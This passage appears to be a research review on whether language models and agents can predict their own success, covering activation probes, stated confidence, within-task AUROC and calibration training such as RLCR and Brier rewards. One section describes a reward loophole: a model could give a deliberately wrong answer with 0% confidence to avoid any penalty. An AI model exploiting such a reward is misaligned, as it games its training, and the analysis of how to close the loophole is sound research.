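If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, the chance of a mixed result, with at least one success and one failure, is 27% with three attempts and 65% with ten. LiveClawBench had 22% mixed tasks with about three attempts each, and Laguna-XS.2 had 41% with ten. Because the number of attempts differed, these figures don't show that Laguna-XS.2 was less consistent.

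The average also depends on how tasks are weighted. With ten attempts, a task with five successes gives 25 pairs of one success and one failure, while a task with one success gives nine. An average weighted by pairs can therefore depend mostly on tasks near the middle of the difficulty range. Iwase and colleagues instead weight every mixed problem equally, so a problem with one correct solution counts as much as one with 60. When the two averages differ, the monitor probably works better on some tasks than on others, as with the three unusual problems that Bulut found.

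Having few mixed tasks also widens the confidence intervals. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested hidden-state probes on 142 mixed tasks. With a standard error of 0.019, they could exclude a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not one of 0.53. Hathidara could compare agents before and after training only on tasks that were mixed for both, and warns that few remained.

A within-task version of the study by Kaddour and colleagues would still be feasible. If each model attempted the same 100 tasks ten times and 40 of the tasks had both successes and failures, the standard error of the within-task AUROC would be roughly 0.03 to 0.05, depending on how evenly the two were split. That would be somewhat more precise than the published pooled figures, but it would require 1,000 runs per model instead of 100, each taking up to about 15 minutes.

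## Does a model know more about its chances than it says, or than an outsider could tell?

A model's stated confidence may leave out information that its activations or token probabilities contain. Researchers can check this by comparing how well all three predict success. But even if the activations predict success well, the model may have no special insight into itself, because a different model might predict the same outcomes equally well from the same text. To test for such insight, researchers need to have models predict each other's success as well as their own.

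### How a linear probe works

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the simplest kinds of probe. The researchers gave a model a question and recorded its activations at the last token of the question, before it had generated any of the answer. At one layer of the network, these activations are a long list of numbers, h. The model then answered, and the researchers marked the answer right or wrong. They averaged the lists for the questions the model got right and, separately, for those it got wrong. If w is the first average minus the second, and m is the point halfway between them, the score for a new question is

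score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

For example, suppose there are only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and m is (2, 1). A new question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, which puts it on the right-answer side of the midpoint. The second activation has no effect, because its average is the same for right and wrong answers. The scores aren't probabilities, so the researchers evaluated them with AUROC.

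A fair test of the probe needs questions that weren't used to build it or choose its layer. The researchers set aside 10,000 trivia questions just for choosing the layer. Early layers predicted success poorly, and the best layer was usually between the middle and the end of the network.

### Probes against stated confidence

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each model's probe on trivia questions and tested it on other trivia and five new question sets. They also asked each model how likely it was to answer correctly, from 0 to 100%. As an outside comparison, they trained an "assessor" to predict the same trivia outcomes from embeddings of the questions produced by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

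| Questions | Stated confidence | Outside assessor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The probes did much better than stated confidence on everything except the word problems, though not for every model. On simple arithmetic, for example, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for its probe.

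The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from recorded outcomes, which the models didn't have when they stated their confidence. However, the probes worked well with only 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the results from the full set of 48,540. A probe probably can't learn much about which topics are hard from so few questions, so most of the information must already have been in the activations.

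The probes may have failed on word problems because they were trained on trivia. Probes trained and tested on the same set of questions did reasonably well on every set. The questions that some models answered with "I don't know" tended to have the lowest probe scores, but this correlation doesn't show that the models use the probe's direction to decide whether to answer.

A probe may also pick up little more than the wording of the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree, and compared them with a classifier that used only the words in the prompt. At the earliest layer where a probe worked, it did not beat the classifier in 12 of 24 combinations of model and question set, including 9 of the 11 with factual questions. At its best layer, the probe beat the classifier in all 24, but they had kept only the combinations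 in which it did so at some layer.

### Do token probabilities do better?

Token probabilities can be almost useless for predicting whether an answer is correct when a model reasons before answering. In *STEP* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks after writing out their reasoning. Three standard statistics of the final output, including its entropy, had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.59.

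Yu and colleagues then cut off the reasoning after each step, asked for an answer, and recorded the probability of the option the model eventually chose. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average of these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.84. A high average means the model favoured its final answer early. This probably happens more on easy questions, so the average may mostly measure difficulty.

Token probabilities aren't always better than stated confidence, and combining the two brought no improvement in Li and colleagues' web research.

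### Probes on agent runs

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used probes to stop agent runs that were likely to fail. Three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters each did 800 runs in TextCraft, a game about crafting items, and 800 in WebShop. After each of the first six rounds, a probe predicted failure from the activations at the last token of the agent's action. The probes were logistic regressions, which learn a weight for each activation. No task appeared in both the training and the test data.

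In TextCraft, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.86 after one round. In WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three. The researchers also built a predictor from the agent's visible behaviour, such as the probabilities of its action tokens and the number of error messages. This predictor was barely better than chance after the first round, and adding its features did not improve the probe.

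This difference affected how much computation the method saved. With a target of letting 95% of successful runs finish, the probe saved 41.6% of the tokens Qwen3-1.7B generated in WebShop, while the behavioural predictor saved 9.9%.

However, the behavioural predictor had no information about the task's content, while an agent's activations can reflect the whole task description. The probe could therefore have outperformed it by recognizing hard tasks. Keeping the test tasks out of the training data prevents a probe from memorizing their outcomes, but the probe can still learn what hard tasks have in common. A predictor trained on the task descriptions would have been a better comparison.

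Task difficulty is a less obvious explanation for the rise in WebShop, because the shopping request is available from the start. But the search results may show that a request is hard to fulfil, even in runs that succeed. Ruan and colleagues collected four or eight runs of every task, so their data could show whether the probes separate successes from failures on the same task.

### A replay study with a length baseline

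Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made that within-task comparison for two stronger coding models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They fed the exact tokens of each run in the Latent Programming Horizons collection back into the model that produced them and recorded its activations at four layers after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns.

The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Only one combination of layer and turn was significantly above chance after correction for multiple tests, with an AUROC of 0.551 for the Qwen model. A probe given a feature that encoded the outcome had an AUROC of 1, so the method worked.

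The researchers compared the probes with a baseline that used only three features: the number of tokens so far, its logarithm, and the number of turns. On Laguna-XS.2's runs, this baseline had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every checkpoint:

| Turns observed | Baseline's lead in pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.093 |
| 5 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.029 |

Within tasks, the length baseline scored only 0.502 to 0.503. After a fixed number of turns, the amount of text probably depends mostly on the task, for example on how long the bug report is. So length can help identify hard tasks without showing how a particular attempt is going.

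The probe did worse than length alone, even though the activations encoded length almost perfectly. It had to fit 2,048 weights, and some of what it learned from the training tasks may not have applied to new ones.

The study could have missed a small effect, such as a within-task AUROC of 0.53 for Laguna-XS.2. The researchers could rule out an AUROC of about 0.55 or higher, but that limit assumes a single test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Correcting for tests at several layers and checkpoints would raise it. The researchers also left out Laguna-XS.2's runs of more than 16,000 tokens because of memory limits, so the result may not apply to its longest runs.

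The two agent studies are compatible. Ruan and colleagues calculated their AUROCs across different tasks, and their small models may also fail in more obvious ways. Neither study compared its probes with the agent's stated confidence, so we don't know whether activations predict the outcome of a run better than the agent does when asked.

### Testing for privileged self-knowledge

A model has privileged self-knowledge about its success if it can use information that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. Accurate self-prediction isn't enough to show this, because an outsider might be just as accurate. Predicting more accurately than one outsider isn't enough either, because the model may be better at judging answers in general.

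A better test has two models each predict both their own success and the other's. Each model is the predictor once and the target once in both the average AUROC for self-prediction and the average for predicting the other, so general differences in skill cancel out. If the models had self-knowledge, the self-prediction average would be higher.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran this test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on about 10,000 questions to predict whether a given model would be right, then tested them on about 3,500 others. The predictor received only the question in one version, and also the target model's answer in the other.

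| Predictor and target | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen predicts Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama predicts Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen predicts Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama predicts Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |

When the predictors could see the answer, models were slightly worse on average at judging their own answers than other models were, at 0.813 against 0.830. Qwen judged Llama's answers much better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it scores 83.5% on the exam to Llama's 78.3%. A model that has learned something false is also likely to accept its own wrong answer when checking it.

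With the question alone, self-prediction was ahead by about 0.012 AUROC, and by 0.005 and 0.009 in two pairs of smaller models. These differences are too small to interpret, because repeating the training can apparently shift a result by about as much. Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself appears in both of the smaller pairs, with AUROCs of 0.719 and 0.730. The results still leave room for a small amount of self-knowledge, such as Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022.

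Training might have hidden any self-knowledge the models had, so the researchers also tested five models without training, in all 25 combinations of predictor and target. The average AUROC was 0.685 when models predicted their own success and 0.694 when they predicted another model's. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five targets, and it predicted the success of each of the other four models better than its own.

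### Judging one's own patches

The same method applies to a test in which Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro each judge patches by both models. Both judges rated GPT's patches higher, so GPT appeared to favour its own work and Gemini did not. Averaged over the two judges, however, the mean estimate was 73% for a judge's own patches and 71% for the other model's, so there was almost no favouritism overall. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that self-preference can't explain the overconfidence, which appeared in all four combinations of judge and author.

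The average AUROC was 0.56 for a judge's own patches and 0.47 for the other model's. Gemini did about equally well on both (0.57 and 0.55), so most of the difference came from GPT. With so few patches, the difference is well within sampling error. The judges also had no record of how the patches were produced, so a model could use self-knowledge only if it recognized its own typical mistakes. The comparison did not include patches or judgements from Claude.

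### Predicting success without access to the self

If a model's access to itself adds little to its predictions, other models' records should also be useful for predicting its success. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models, including its own. It then predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 after training on its own record alone. The combined records contained eight times as many examples, which could account for part of the gain.

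The jointly trained predictor also did well on Phi-3-mini, whose record it was not trained on, with an AUROC of 0.876 compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on that record. A version given only the question, the chosen option and the answering model's name had an AUROC of 0.852, which fell only to 0.847 without the name. Most of what the predictor learned therefore applied to any of the models.

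So a company could use one predictor for many models, including those whose activations it can't access. To check a model's answers, the company would do better to use another model that knows the subject than the one that wrote them.

An outside predictor still needs a record of outcomes on similar questions to be well calibrated. When Xiao and colleagues applied their MMLU-trained predictor to trivia questions, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained one. Recalibrating it on 5% of the trivia data reduced its ECE to 0.031.

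The results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that a model's own activations may be more useful on unfamiliar topics. The outside assessor predicted success on trivia better than the probe for five of the six models, but the probe was usually better on new factual questions. But the assessor was a weak comparison, because embeddings of a question may contain little of the knowledge needed to answer it. A probe on a different language model's activations would be a fairer test of whether the advantage comes from access to the model's own activations.

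Xiao and colleagues tested single questions, where a predictor can do well by recognizing hard ones. An agent might have a different kind of privileged knowledge, about which of its attempts at the same task is going wrong. In Li and colleagues' study of web research, a monitor outperformed an agent's own confidence, but that comparison pooled different questions and tested only one agent, so it doesn't settle whether agents have this knowledge.

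A stricter experiment would have two agents each attempt the same tasks several times. At the same step of each run, both agents would read the same record and estimate the chance of success, and researchers would compare their within-task AUROCs. The agent that did the work would also give an estimate without rereading the record, to show whether having done the work helps.

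## Can prompting or training improve self-prediction?

A new prompt or further training can improve an overconfident agent's calibration just by lowering its stated confidence. This brings the agent's confidence closer to its success rate but adds no information about which runs will fail. To find out whether a method did more than this, researchers need to measure AUROC as well as ECE, or compare how much confidence changed on successes and on failures.

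### Asking a reviewer to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues tested an "adversarial" reviewer that differs from the ordinary reviewer of a finished patch only in its instructions. It must search for edge cases, failure modes and gaps, and report them before estimating the chance of success.

One task was to make the online catalogue OpenLibrary return a missing identifier in its search results. The patch added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch, but failed. The ordinary reviewer had found the change consistent with the rest of the code and estimated an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer had found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the response, and estimated a 25% chance.

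Across the three models, the share of failed patches given an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The table compares the two reviewers.

| Model | ECE, ordinary → adversarial | AUROC, ordinary → adversarial | Fall in estimate on working patches | Fall on failed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 5 points | 18 points |
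| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 8 points | 16 points |

The new prompt lowered GPT's estimates almost equally for working and failed patches, so it didn't improve their ranking. Platt scaling, which passes every estimate through the same S-shaped curve, lowered GPT's ECE much further, to 0.01. The ECE is probably this low because the curve was fitted to the outcomes of the same 100 tasks. On 100 new tasks, chance variation would typically leave a gap of about 0.04 between the predicted and observed success rates, even if the forecaster knew the true rate.

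Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failed patches than on working ones, as they would if the models had found real bugs, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). Claude's AUROC was 0.64, the same as for its estimates before the attempt, when it had no patch to review.

The adversarial estimates were still poor as probabilities. Their Brier scores were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude, while always predicting each agent's success rate would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The adversarial estimates also cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

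Another way to lower a model's confidence is to use the lower of its estimates from before and after the attempt. This reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude, and gave GPT most of the calibration benefit of the adversarial review. The ranking changed little, with AUROC within 0.02 of the ordinary reviewer's for all three models.

Kaddour and colleagues also find that, with adversarial review, the three models agreed less often and were correct more often when they did agree. An estimate above 50% counted as a prediction of success. Before the attempt, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. With adversarial review, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were correct in 38% of those cases. However, the agents failed most of the tasks, so lowering estimates below 50% would make more of the shared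 predictions correct even if review did not help the models tell correct patches from incorrect ones.

### Why the Brier score favours the true probability

Reinforcement learning is a more direct way to change what a model reports. The model generates outputs, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Reasoning models usually get a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and expressing doubt does not increase the reward.

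Suppose that an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states a confidence of q. With the Brier score as a penalty, the model gets −(1 − q)² if the answer is correct and −q² if it is wrong. The expected reward is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −p + 2pq − q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

As with the trajectory proper score, only the first term depends on the stated confidence q, and it is highest when q equals p. If p is 0.6, stating 60% confidence yields −0.24 on average, stating 90% yields −0.33, and stating 100% yields −0.40.

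This encourages accurate confidence but creates a bad incentive for choosing answers. The remaining term, −p(1 − p), is zero when an answer is certain to be wrong, so a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately absurd answer and stating 0% confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, remove that incentive by adding the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer. Since the added reward has an expected value of p, the total becomes

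p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The model still does best by stating its true chance of being correct, p, which now earns an average reward of p². Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. With honest confidence, a guess with a 50% chance of being correct earns 0.25 on average, compared with zero for a deliberately wrong answer.

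Not every proper scoring rule allows this. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being correct has an expected total of −0.31, so the deliberately wrong answer scores higher, at zero. The same is true for any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct. A larger reward for correctness lowers that threshold but can't remove it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

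### Training on single answers

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The model had to reason, answer, write out what might be wrong, and then state its confidence.

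The table gives results on complete HotpotQA questions and average results on six other question sets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are correct.

| Method | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets AUROC | Other sets ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
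| Reward for correctness only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness answered 63% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and its ECE of 0.37 is what it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. The RLCR model was nearly as accurate, at 62%, and separated right from wrong answers much better. Separation also improved on the other question sets, so the model had learned more than HotpotQA's success rate. Its probabilities transferred less well, with an average error of 21 percentage points on the unfamiliar sets.

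RLCR did less well on mathematics, where its AUROC after training on 15,000 problems was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the classifier. Damani and colleagues matched the classifier by training the model on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 before RLCR, but the model's accuracy on other subjects then fell from 51% to 44%.

Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the new reward. But its Brier score was 0.21 with the analysis and 0.23 without it, and always stating its success rate would also have scored about 0.23. The written analysis may therefore have contributed much of the model's ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, although the comparison doesn't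 include AUROC.

*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps correctness minus the Brier score as the total reward and also uses confidence the model states during its reasoning.

### Copying the agreement among sampled answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of the confidence it should state. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, built those examples from the model's own behaviour. They sampled several answers to each question and measured how many matched the most common one. They then set the target confidence to how often answers with that level of agreement were correct. If answers with 90% agreement were correct 60% of the time, for example, the model learned to state about 60%.

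After GPT-4.1-mini was trained on academic multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and trivia, its AUROC on new mathematics problems rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Accuracy hardly changed in any subject, so better answers can't explain the improvement.

In an additional experiment, Steyvers and colleagues used the raw agreement among samples as the training target, without converting it to an accuracy. AUROC was about the same, but ECE was 0.27 higher on average. The conversion had therefore improved calibration but had little effect on discrimination, which came from the agreement among samples.

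The gains were smaller on subjects outside the training data. For a model trained on all three subjects, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75 on medical questions and from 0.58 to 0.63 on legal ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the model became better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct (AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73), but its confidence became less well calibrated (ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18).

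The training also didn't transfer to a different way of asking about confidence. In a second task, the model saw two questions and had to choose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on these comparisons improved them but not the stated percentages, and training on percentages didn't improve the comparisons. Training on both tasks improved both for GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama 3.1 70B, it improved the percentages, but the comparisons were slightly worse than after training on comparisons alone. A model that has learned to state good probabilities for its answers may therefore need separate training to predict the outcome of a run.

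### A failed experiment on Gemma 3 4B

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried a similar method on a small model and registered the analysis in advance. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The target confidence depended on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

To avoid training the model on wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions for which the most common answer was correct. This removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. After training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of new questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. The preregistered plan required stopping at this point.

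In an exploratory follow-up, Cacioli put the other 893 questions back, and AUROC rose to 0.774. When he shuffled the targets so that the confidence in each example no longer matched the question, AUROC was 0.501. The improvement therefore depended on matching the targets to the questions, not just on practice in stating a percentage.

The retrained model gave its confidence as either 5% or 95% on 992 of the 1,000 test questions. It was right on 22% of the 494 questions where it gave 5%, and on 77% of the 498 where it gave 95%. Its average confidence matched its success rate of 50%, so its overconfidence was about zero, but both values were off by about 18 percentage points. Replacing 5% with 22% and 95% with 77% would correct this.

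Accuracy was 7.5 points lower after training, so the experiment can't show whether the model got better at judging its answers or started giving answers that were easier to judge. The result also comes from one model and one training run. The clearest finding is that this kind of training needs many examples of failure, which matters for agents because developers often train them only on successful runs.

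### Asking a model whether it knows

In RLCR and in Cacioli's experiment, the model stated its confidence after answering. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to predict success without seeing their answer. They gave the model each trivia question in two separate conversations. In one, the model answered the question, and in the other it said only whether it knew the answer.

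The model gets one point for a correct answer and another if its "yes" or "no" matches the outcome. As with RLCR, the point for correctness removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose and claim ignorance. To train on a reward that depends on both conversations, Park and colleagues used an evolution strategy. They made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, and moved the original's weights towards those of the copies that scored best.

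After training, five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters all improved on type 2 d′, a measure that Fleming and Lau advise against. The probability the models gave to "yes" is more reliable evidence. Its AUROC rose to about 0.75 for the three Qwen models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 0.60.

A general shift toward "yes" or toward "no" can't explain these gains, because the smallest Qwen model said "yes" less often after training (38% of the time instead of 54%), while the 3-billion-parameter model said it more often (51% instead of 18%). Both became better at separating the questions they could answer from those they couldn't. The larger model also became much more accurate, which could account for part of its gain, but the smaller model's accuracy fell slightly.

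Park and colleagues also tested whether the models were just reacting to familiar topics. They taught the smallest Qwen model facts about invented events, then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia. On questions about the invented events, type 2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, but the other figures reported for this test make the result much less convincing. The model answered 51.09% of the questions correctly, so its self-assessment would have been right 48.91% of the time if it had always said "no". It was actually right 48.97% of the time. Unless one of these figures is wrong, the model said "no" to almost everything, and the rise in d′ comes from a few "yes" answers.

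Recalling a fact is also much simpler than completing a task. Park and colleagues point out that an agent has to judge what it can do, often through steps whose results are hard to predict.

### Training on the outcome of whole runs

Hathidara applied the Brier reward to an agent that states, with every action, the chance that the whole run will succeed. When the run ends, the outcome Y (1 for success, 0 for failure) supplies the label for every step in it, and each stated confidence c earns

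1 − (c − Y)²

By the derivation above, the best value of c is the probability of eventual success given everything the agent has seen so far.

The training algorithm, GRPO, has the agent attempt a task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average for that task. These attempts also provide the outcome labels, so labeling requires no extra runs. Any step that states its confidence in the required format earns a further 0.2 points.

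The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three text environments: household tasks in ALFWorld, puzzles in TextWorld, and purchases in WebShop.

### Learning from recorded runs

For offline training, Hathidara recorded one run per game by the untrained agent and cut each run into prefixes. The model read a prefix, proposed an action and stated its confidence, and the program scored that confidence against the recorded outcome. Part of the reward was for matching the recorded action. The model's proposed actions were never carried out in the game, so they did not affect the outcome.

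The table gives pooled AUROCs on held-out recordings and two comparisons. Token entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, so low entropy counts as a prediction of success.

| Signal | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Token entropy, untrained | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
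| Token entropy, trained | 0.660 | 0.399 | 0.430 |
| Step number and output length only, trained | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |

Stated confidence improved partly because the model learned to report it as instructed. The untrained model often left out its confidence or wrote it in the wrong format, and the program recorded 50% whenever this happened. On the steps where it gave a readable number, the untrained model's AUROC was 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld, so training added at most about 0.07 and 0.10, rather than 0.16 and 0.14.

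Much of what remained came from position. Step number and output length alone predicted success better than trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld. After Hathidara removed the part of confidence that these two could explain, AUROC was 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811 in the three environments, compared with close to 0.5 before training. So training added information to the stated confidence beyond step number and output length.

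Yet the untrained model's token entropy already provided a comparable signal in two of the three environments to anyone with access to token probabilities. With position and length removed in the same way, its AUROC was 0.707 in ALFWorld, 0.586 in TextWorld and 0.810 in WebShop. Training also damaged that signal. In ALFWorld, average entropy fell to about a sixth of its earlier value as the model became more certain of its wording, and in TextWorld and WebShop low entropy became a sign of failure.

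Six rewards for confidence gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88 on WebShop, too close to rank. One of them, 1 − |c − Y|, where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, isn't a proper scoring rule because a model maximises its expected reward by stating 0% or 100%. A reward can teach a model which runs are more likely to succeed without favouring the true probability, but it must favour the true probability if the stated confidences are to be accurate.

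### Learning from live runs

Recorded data with one run per game can't show whether an agent recognizes its failing attempts. In each of the 120 rounds of the live experiments, the ALFWorld agent attempted four tasks six times each and learned from its own runs. Hathidara then tested it on 128 new tasks. As a control, he trained another copy that earned points for success and correct format but not for good predictions.

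All four live versions added a term to the Brier reward. Two added a "spread" term, 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is largest at a confidence of 50% and is meant to keep the agent away from the extremes. The other two added a "dispersion" term, which rewards confidence far from the average for that task. One version in each pair was also "balanced", meaning that successes and failures had equal weight.

| Version | Mean confidence | ECE | Early pooled AUROC | Change in early within-task AUROC |
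|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.5% | 0.419 | 0.689 | |
| Format reward only | 47.4% | 0.429 | 0.708 | −0.054 |
| Brier, spread | 16.1% | 0.115 | 0.761 | −0.059 |
| Balanced Brier, spread | 16.3% | 0.114 | 0.765 | −0.026 |
| Brier, dispersion | 8.5% | 0.054 | 0.790 | −0.092 |
| Balanced Brier, dispersion | 8.2% | 0.053 | 0.737 | −0.031 |

"Early" means the first three steps of a run, when a step counter does no better than chance. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20% in every version.

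Most of the fall in ECE came from the agents stating lower probabilities. Only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful runs, so an agent that always stated that rate would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, depending on the version. The trained agents' Brier scores were in the same range, down from 0.250 before training. Over whole runs, their probabilities therefore predicted success about as well as a constant would.

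The spread term also kept two of the versions from being fully calibrated. When it is combined with the ordinary Brier reward, the expected reward is highest when c is (p + 0.2)/1.4 instead of the true probability p. An agent certain to fail would do best to state 14%, and one with a 5% chance of success would do best to state 18%. The version trained on this combination stated 16% on average.

In their early predictions, all four versions separated successful runs from failed ones better than the untrained agent did, as measured by pooled AUROC, while the control did not improve significantly. Their early Brier scores, from 0.137 to 0.157, were slightly better than the 0.15 to 0.16 that a constant forecast would get. Of the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, 56% to 66% belonged to successful runs, compared with 49% before training.

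The agents mainly learned to recognize hard tasks sooner. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step of every task when it always chose its most probable output. After training, confidence at the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action, had a pooled AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. At that step, the agent still couldn't tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task.

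No version improved within-task AUROC over the first three steps, the measure Hathidara had chosen in advance. The changes in the table are all negative, but none is distinguishable from zero, and they cover only the 7 to 13 tasks that had both successes and failures before and after training. Matching attempts by step number as well gave no significant change either. Brier with dispersion did beat the format-only control by 0.127 in early within-task AUROC, but that comparison covered only five tasks, and a few of the roughly 100 differences in the paper would look significant by chance.

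The reward may explain why the agents learned which tasks are hard but not which attempts at a task will succeed. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward favours lower confidence at every step of each attempt, so the agent learns that such tasks are hard. It can learn what distinguishes a successful attempt only from tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail. Hathidara concludes that better predictions of which attempts at a task will succeed will need a training signal that directly contrasts them.

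### A weaker result on TextWorld

When Hathidara repeated the live training on TextWorld with the Brier reward and the spread term, within-task AUROC did improve early in the run, but there was no gain over whole runs. On tasks with mixed outcomes both before and after training, early AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps, and both intervals exclude zero.

The improvement is hard to credit to the calibration reward. Averaged over all mixed tasks, early within-task AUROC rose from 0.476 to 0.506, which is still chance level, while the format-only control reached 0.517. Training also raised the agent's success rate from 15% to 26%, which changed the kind of attempts it had to tell apart. Hathidara therefore reports the gain without attributing it to either the calibration reward or better formatting.

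The other live experiments are inconclusive. On ALFWorld, the pooled AUROC of a 14-billion-parameter version of the model rose from 0.697 to 0.729, a difference within sampling error, and too few tasks had both successful and failed runs for a within-task comparison. On live WebShop, the agent succeeded in less than 2% of runs with or without training. Each live version comes from a single training run, so another random seed could change the ranking of the four ALFWorld versions. These small models also failed most of their tasks, and an agent that usually succeeds would produce far fewer failures for training with the same reward.

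## Do better self-predictions lead to better decisions?

Prompting and training improved calibration more reliably than they improved ranking. How much either improvement helps depends on the decision the predictions inform.

### When to accept a task

Suppose a success is worth G, a failure costs L, and declining the task is worth nothing. An agent with a chance p of succeeding can expect to earn pG − (1 − p)L by accepting. This is positive when

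p > L / (G + L)

If a success earns a dollar and a failure costs a dollar, the agent should accept any task with a better than even chance of success. If a failure costs nine dollars, it should accept only tasks with a chance above 90%.

Applying this rule requires calibrated probabilities. Suppose an agent is offered 100 tasks, and it wins one dollar for each success and loses one dollar for each failure. Its chance of success is 80% on 50 of the tasks and 20% on the rest. The table compares three forecasters. The first gives the true chances, the second ranks the tasks correctly but gives 95% for the easier ones and 70% for the harder ones, and the third gives 50% for every task.

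| Decision | States 80% or 20% | States 95% or 70% | States 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every task above 50% | Accepts 50, earns $30 | Accepts 100, earns $0 | Accepts none, earns $0 |
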